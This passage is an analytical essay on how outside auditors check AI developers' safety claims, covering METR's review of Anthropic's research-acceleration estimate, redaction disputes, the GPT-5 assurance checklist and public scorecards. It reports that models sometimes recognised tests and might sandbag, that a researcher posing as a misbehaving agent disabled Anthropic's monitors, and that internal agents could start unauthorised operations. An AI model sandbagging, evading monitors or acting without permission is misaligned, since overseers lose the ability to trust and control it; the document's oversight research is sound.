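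An auditor working before release would not have had weeks of public use to draw on, and neither would one who considered only the evidence the developer cited. The second auditor could have correctly judged the May argument inadequate but would have been wrong to infer that the model was dangerous. Auditors should therefore say separately whether they believe a claim and whether the developer's own evidence supports it, as METR did here.

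### Eleven weeks on one question

METR directly investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours. The auditor with 60 claims and 240 hours had less than a quarter of that time to cover the whole company.

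Anthropic gave METR data on each main stage of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, and its own analyses of how much AI was helping, according to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also supplied forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked at staffing figures and employee surveys but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

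The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and divided this by how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025, so a result of 1 would mean no change in pace. Bot Mutiny gives these results.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
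|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. At the low end, the choice of method matters more, because reasonable alternatives bring the estimate down to 1.1, which is barely an acceleration. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had calculated 1.9 correctly would miss most of the uncertainty in that figure.

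The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent acceleration may not be real. If other companies' models are more tuned to benchmarks, including them may make the comparison less reliable.

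Access to internal models made a difference. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen one sudden jump and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. That account no longer fits once METR's data on internal models are included, and an earlier published estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This illustrates why an auditor should look at models the public can't use, though it supports wider access as much as tracing one claim in depth.

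METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, Lorica reports. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times the old pace, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. If the true overall figure were 1.4, AI would add only about 0.3.

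The measurements also cover mostly well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear answers. METR's conclusion applies only to these tasks, and Anthropic could be improving its models more slowly at messier work. Even 1,100 hours of investigation couldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the tests themselves.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports the company's statement that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and systems.

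The private version of the same risk report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public wording was "not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

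The public sentence was arguably true, since the private estimate of 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5. An auditor doing a light check would have passed the sentence because the estimate was below two. The auditor could recognise the problem only by considering the size of the estimate and its uncertainty.

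The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version sets a threshold at capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI's own contribution plausibly explains the increase. An indicator at 1.97 is only 1.5% short of two, so even a small error could be material.

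In its companion review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early warning threshold it had set for itself. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, reads the results as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its share prospectus, which Cotra cites, Anthropic was more cautious, warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

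### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

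The redactions affect METR's conclusions unequally. Readers can examine the AECI estimate behind the claim that progress has roughly doubled, including its less favourable versions. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI. According to Mowshowitz, readers also can't see the analysis of possible bottlenecks, even though METR's failure to find any is one of its most worrying results. Readers who doubt the 80% figure therefore have no practical way to check it.

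METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert might therefore have reached a different judgement.

Others are already building on these conclusions. Cotra reasons that progress comes from computing power as well as from the methods researchers improve, so doubling overall progress would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally in finding better methods, the boost to labour must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she suggests that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. This is a reasonable use of the report, but the calculation would considerably magnify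 any error in METR's unseen reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic's redactions to the first sabotage report were small, and it invited METR to comment on them. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged that the company had marked its cuts accurately and struck a reasonable balance. A year later, METR's assessment went much deeper, but the public saw a much smaller part of the evidence METR found most convincing. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since evidence that reveals more about how a company does its research is also more useful to competitors.

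On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report by 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that Anthropic could instead justify each redaction.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She gave one general reason for all the redactions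 instead of explaining each one.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn from the evidence, but a confidential copy would reach far fewer people than publication would. The copy could still leak, and members of parliament would need expert help to judge whether METR had interpreted the data correctly. The AI Security Institute might be able to help, since it already works with Anthropic on model safety. Having a second group of specialists read the same evidence would raise public confidence more than Anthropic's agreement with the findings. Anthropic was preparing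 to sell shares when the report came out, and some investors would welcome the news that it was improving its models twice as fast.

### How much this supports depth

METR's reviews are good evidence that close, persistent questioning finds faults that a check of documents would probably miss. An auditor could have found only one of the faults described here, the miscounted survey answer, by comparing two figures. To find the others, someone had to question an answer that looked complete or notice a missing step in an argument.

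METR's reviews are weaker evidence that auditors should follow every link down to the raw records. In its detailed account of its 2025 process, METR does not mention matching test results to the released version of the model, or checking whether managers read those results before approving release. Most of its objections came from thinking hard about the argument and asking Anthropic for more information. In NIST's terms, METR examined a few objects very rigorously. A full trace of the hacking claim would also test whether those objects belonged together, and METR's reviews provide little evidence of how often that kind of check finds a problem.

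Nobody can estimate an error rate from these reviews either, because neither Anthropic nor METR picked claims at random. Anthropic chose what to argue in its risk reports, and METR reviewed parts that matched its expertise. METR found something significant to criticise in all four of the closer reviews, but these were difficult arguments about uncertain risks, where a critical expert will nearly always find a weak step. The same expert might find nothing wrong with a claim that Anthropic encrypts its weights. The reviews also covered only one company, which had agreed to the scrutiny, so the results may not apply to a developer that has not.

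Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to allowing a comparison of deep and light methods, because METR read one section lightly and investigated another for weeks. The misalignment section contains eight main claims, two of which divide into four narrower ones each. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of it as "relatively lightweight". But the two sections deal with different questions, so any difference in METR's findings could come from the subject instead of the method. In a fairer test, one team would read a section and another would investigate it, without seeing each other's notes.

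The deepest of these investigations take too long to repeat often. Investigating 60 claims at 1,100 hours each would take one person more than 30 years. Most claims are far simpler than whether AI is accelerating research, and the 2025 review shows that a small team can learn something important from one well-chosen follow-up question. An auditor with a few weeks would probably do better to ask many such questions about a handful of arguments than to attempt another eleven-week study.

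## What wide pilot assessments found

METR spent roughly 1,100 hours on one question about Anthropic. Other assessors have covered up to a dozen or so companies but asked much less about each. Nobody appears to have published a light check of all of a single developer's claims, which is what the breadth-first auditor with 60 claims would produce.

### Sixty-one public claims

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by AI developers to see how many an outsider could check using only what the company had released with them. The claims came from 16 public documents in which companies set out to show that their models perform well or are safe and reliable. Chaudhury scored each claim on six aspects of reproducibility. Thirteen of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

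The other claims failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or a lack of access to the context in which the company ran it. The hacking claim could fail in all three ways. "Low hacking risk" could mean many different things. A score of 31 out of 100 is hard to interpret if the company doesn't say how many attempts the model had at each task, and outsiders can't rerun the tasks if the company keeps them private. An auditor with inside access could often solve the last two problems, because the company should have the missing details. Access doesn't make a vague claim clearer, so the auditor would first have to get the company to say what it means.

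The 21% is not the share of claims that are true. Anyone can check the 13 verifiable claims, but some of them could be false.

The figure would apply to developers' claims in general only if the 61 claims were a random sample, and Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. If claims from the same document were as similar as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.3), the interval would widen to about 11% to 38%.

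Mahule's larger study covered 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a set of standard tests run at Stanford. On a three-point scale, Mahule found about 38% of claims well supported, about 42% supported but not sufficiently, and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 28.1% were unsubstantiated. Mahule's interval for the well-supported share is 33.5% to 42.8%, which almost exactly matches the formula for independent claims. With a ρ of 0.3, the interval would be roughly 31% to 45%.

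*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper aimed at a leading AI conference, also argues that outsiders are least able to reproduce safety claims, which have the greatest consequences. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a company that published all its hacking tasks would also help hackers.

### The assurance checklist

METR tried a quick way of filling such gaps in 2025, when it had three weeks to test GPT-5 for OpenAI. It could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but people who read some of the transcripts saw that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested. A sufficiently capable model could in principle have faked the results.

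METR therefore asked OpenAI about the assumptions behind its tests, using what it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 summarises some of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the test | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning |
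| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | Its abilities fitted the trend in effective compute, and OpenAI knew of no particular reason why its reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance |

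According to the system card, the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" than in its earlier tests of unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

All of the answers were representations. How much a representation is worth depends on how likely the company would be to give the same answer if that answer were wrong. Suppose METR had thought there was a 10% chance that training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning. If OpenAI's staff would have noticed this and said so half the time, a reassuring answer lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would have done so nine times in ten, it falls to about 1%. The checklist was an easy way to get this information, but METR had little means of telling how likely OpenAI's staff were to notice and report such a problem.

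The exact wording of the answers also matters. OpenAI's summary rules out "direct" pressure on the model's reasoning, but training can also shape reasoning indirectly. Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, wrote that the published report left out details and the checklist's exact wording, though none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Even accurate answers came late. METR pointed out that the risks it was assessing also arise when a company uses a model internally or someone steals it. If METR had found a serious problem, the best time to act would already have passed.

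In November 2025 METR used a longer version for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This version added assurances that OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR said it had assumed the answers were true and had not independently verified them. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

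METR now asks developers for more than assurances, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations at each company. First, METR would analyse incidents involving the company's own models and whether training might be hiding worse behaviour. Second, it would examine whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. Third, it would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research, as METR did at Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR also continues to test individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

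### One assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, a single public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

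METR assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the exercise regularly without waiting for a model release. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations hard to shut down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind this conclusion. METR produced some of it and took the rest from the companies.

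| Question | What METR tested | What METR took from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What harmful actions could agents take? | Performance on benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure | How staff used agents |
| Would agents attempt them? | Cheating during METR's tests | Reports of incidents, and information about training |
| Could an attempt succeed? | Performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and the monitoring software at Anthropic | Descriptions of monitoring, and statements that they had not intentionally trained models' reasoning to look legible |

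The test of Anthropic's monitoring was the deepest part of the work. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company posing as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A written description of the monitors would probably not have shown how easily they failed. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the four-company assessment, and METR had no equivalent test at the other three companies, so the wide assessment's evidence about monitoring was very uneven.

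METR says the range of its analysis and its access to the companies let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier work needed. A review of one company could not have supported a conclusion about internal agents at all four. Breadth should also let readers compare companies, but METR deliberately avoided drawing attention to differences in their abilities or safety, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four has the weakest monitoring.

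METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships. It rarely objected to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and then withdrawn.

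The arrangement probably made it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt. METR writes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its website now also lists Amazon among the companies piloting risk assessments with it.

### Two public scorecards

Companies can't withdraw from an assessment that relies on public information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. They used AI agents to search for disclosures, and people reviewed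 everything the agents found.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This is a serious gap because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is.

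Nearly all of the indicators measure disclosure. One gives a point for releasing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce a company's risk tests. The developer in the hacking example could earn that point by publishing its tasks and prompts, even though it had run the test five times and reported the lowest score. Another gives a point for disclosing risk thresholds, which a company could earn even if it had moved a threshold after seeing the results. IBM's score shows that IBM is unusually open, but not that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

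The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, examines companies' conduct in more depth. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

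| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Some of the indicators cover what outsiders can observe. Four are results from independent safety benchmarks, and others concern reported incidents, military work, lobbying, and how companies have treated whistleblowers. The reviewers also had evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Anyone can find such changes by comparing old and new versions of public policies, and a wide review is a good way to do it.

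The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful about conduct outsiders can't see. It acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. For example, it couldn't grade companies' spending on protecting model weights because they rarely publish it. It used a 35-question survey to try to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can lose marks just for not answering.

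Mistral and xAI were near the bottom of both scorecards. DeepSeek was in the middle group for transparency but failed the safety index. It discloses a fair amount about its models but has published no safety framework. Its transparency score is therefore a poor guide to how the institute's reviewers judged its safety.

### How much these assessments found for the effort

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, for a total of 1,300 scores, in a project that took a year. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and answered one question. But each score provides much less information than METR's answer. A point on the transparency index usually means that a sufficiently detailed statement exists, and the researchers had no access to the company's files to test whether it was accurate.

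The wide assessments were best at identifying missing evidence and, when they tried to, comparing companies. They seldom showed that a stated fact was false. Chaudhury and Mahule judged whether claims had enough public support, and the two scorecards mostly took companies' statements as given. METR's own tests could have exposed a false statement in its four-company assessment, but it had no relevant test for many of the answers. But its closer questioning of Anthropic in 2025 led the company to correct an answer.

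Defenders of wide assessments can reply that missing evidence is itself a finding. If a company announces that its model is below a danger threshold but doesn't describe the test, customers and regulators have good reason not to rely on the announcement, even if it is true. This reply is fair, but it requires the assessor to report the result as "unsupported", because many readers will take a failing score to mean that the claim is false.

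A second reply is that companies disclose more when someone is scoring them. The best evidence is the 2024 edition of the transparency index, which was the first to ask companies for reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in about seven months. Companies made new information public for an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Much of the new information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index, so the index very probably caused the disclosures.

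The average fell back to about 41 in 2025, though the 2024 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which pulled the average down. But the newcomers don't explain the whole fall, because six companies that were scored in both years also lost points. Amazon lost 2, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies had withdrawn information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

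Scoring may also do little to motivate companies that already avoid an embarrassing rank. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, were in the exact middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

There is less evidence that the safety index has improved conduct. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the December 2025 edition, reported that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time, which is some evidence that the index prompts disclosure. But xAI stopped answering in 2026, and the average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, with only Meta improving. The July 2026 edition added one new reviewer and two indicators, on serious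 incidents and military use, so part of the decline may reflect these changes. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is a difference of only 0.03 points.

Meta's improvement is also hard to attribute to the index. The institute praises Meta for a more detailed safety framework, but also notes that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The companies may have been responding to the law, and comparing scores from two editions can't separate the law's effect from the index's.
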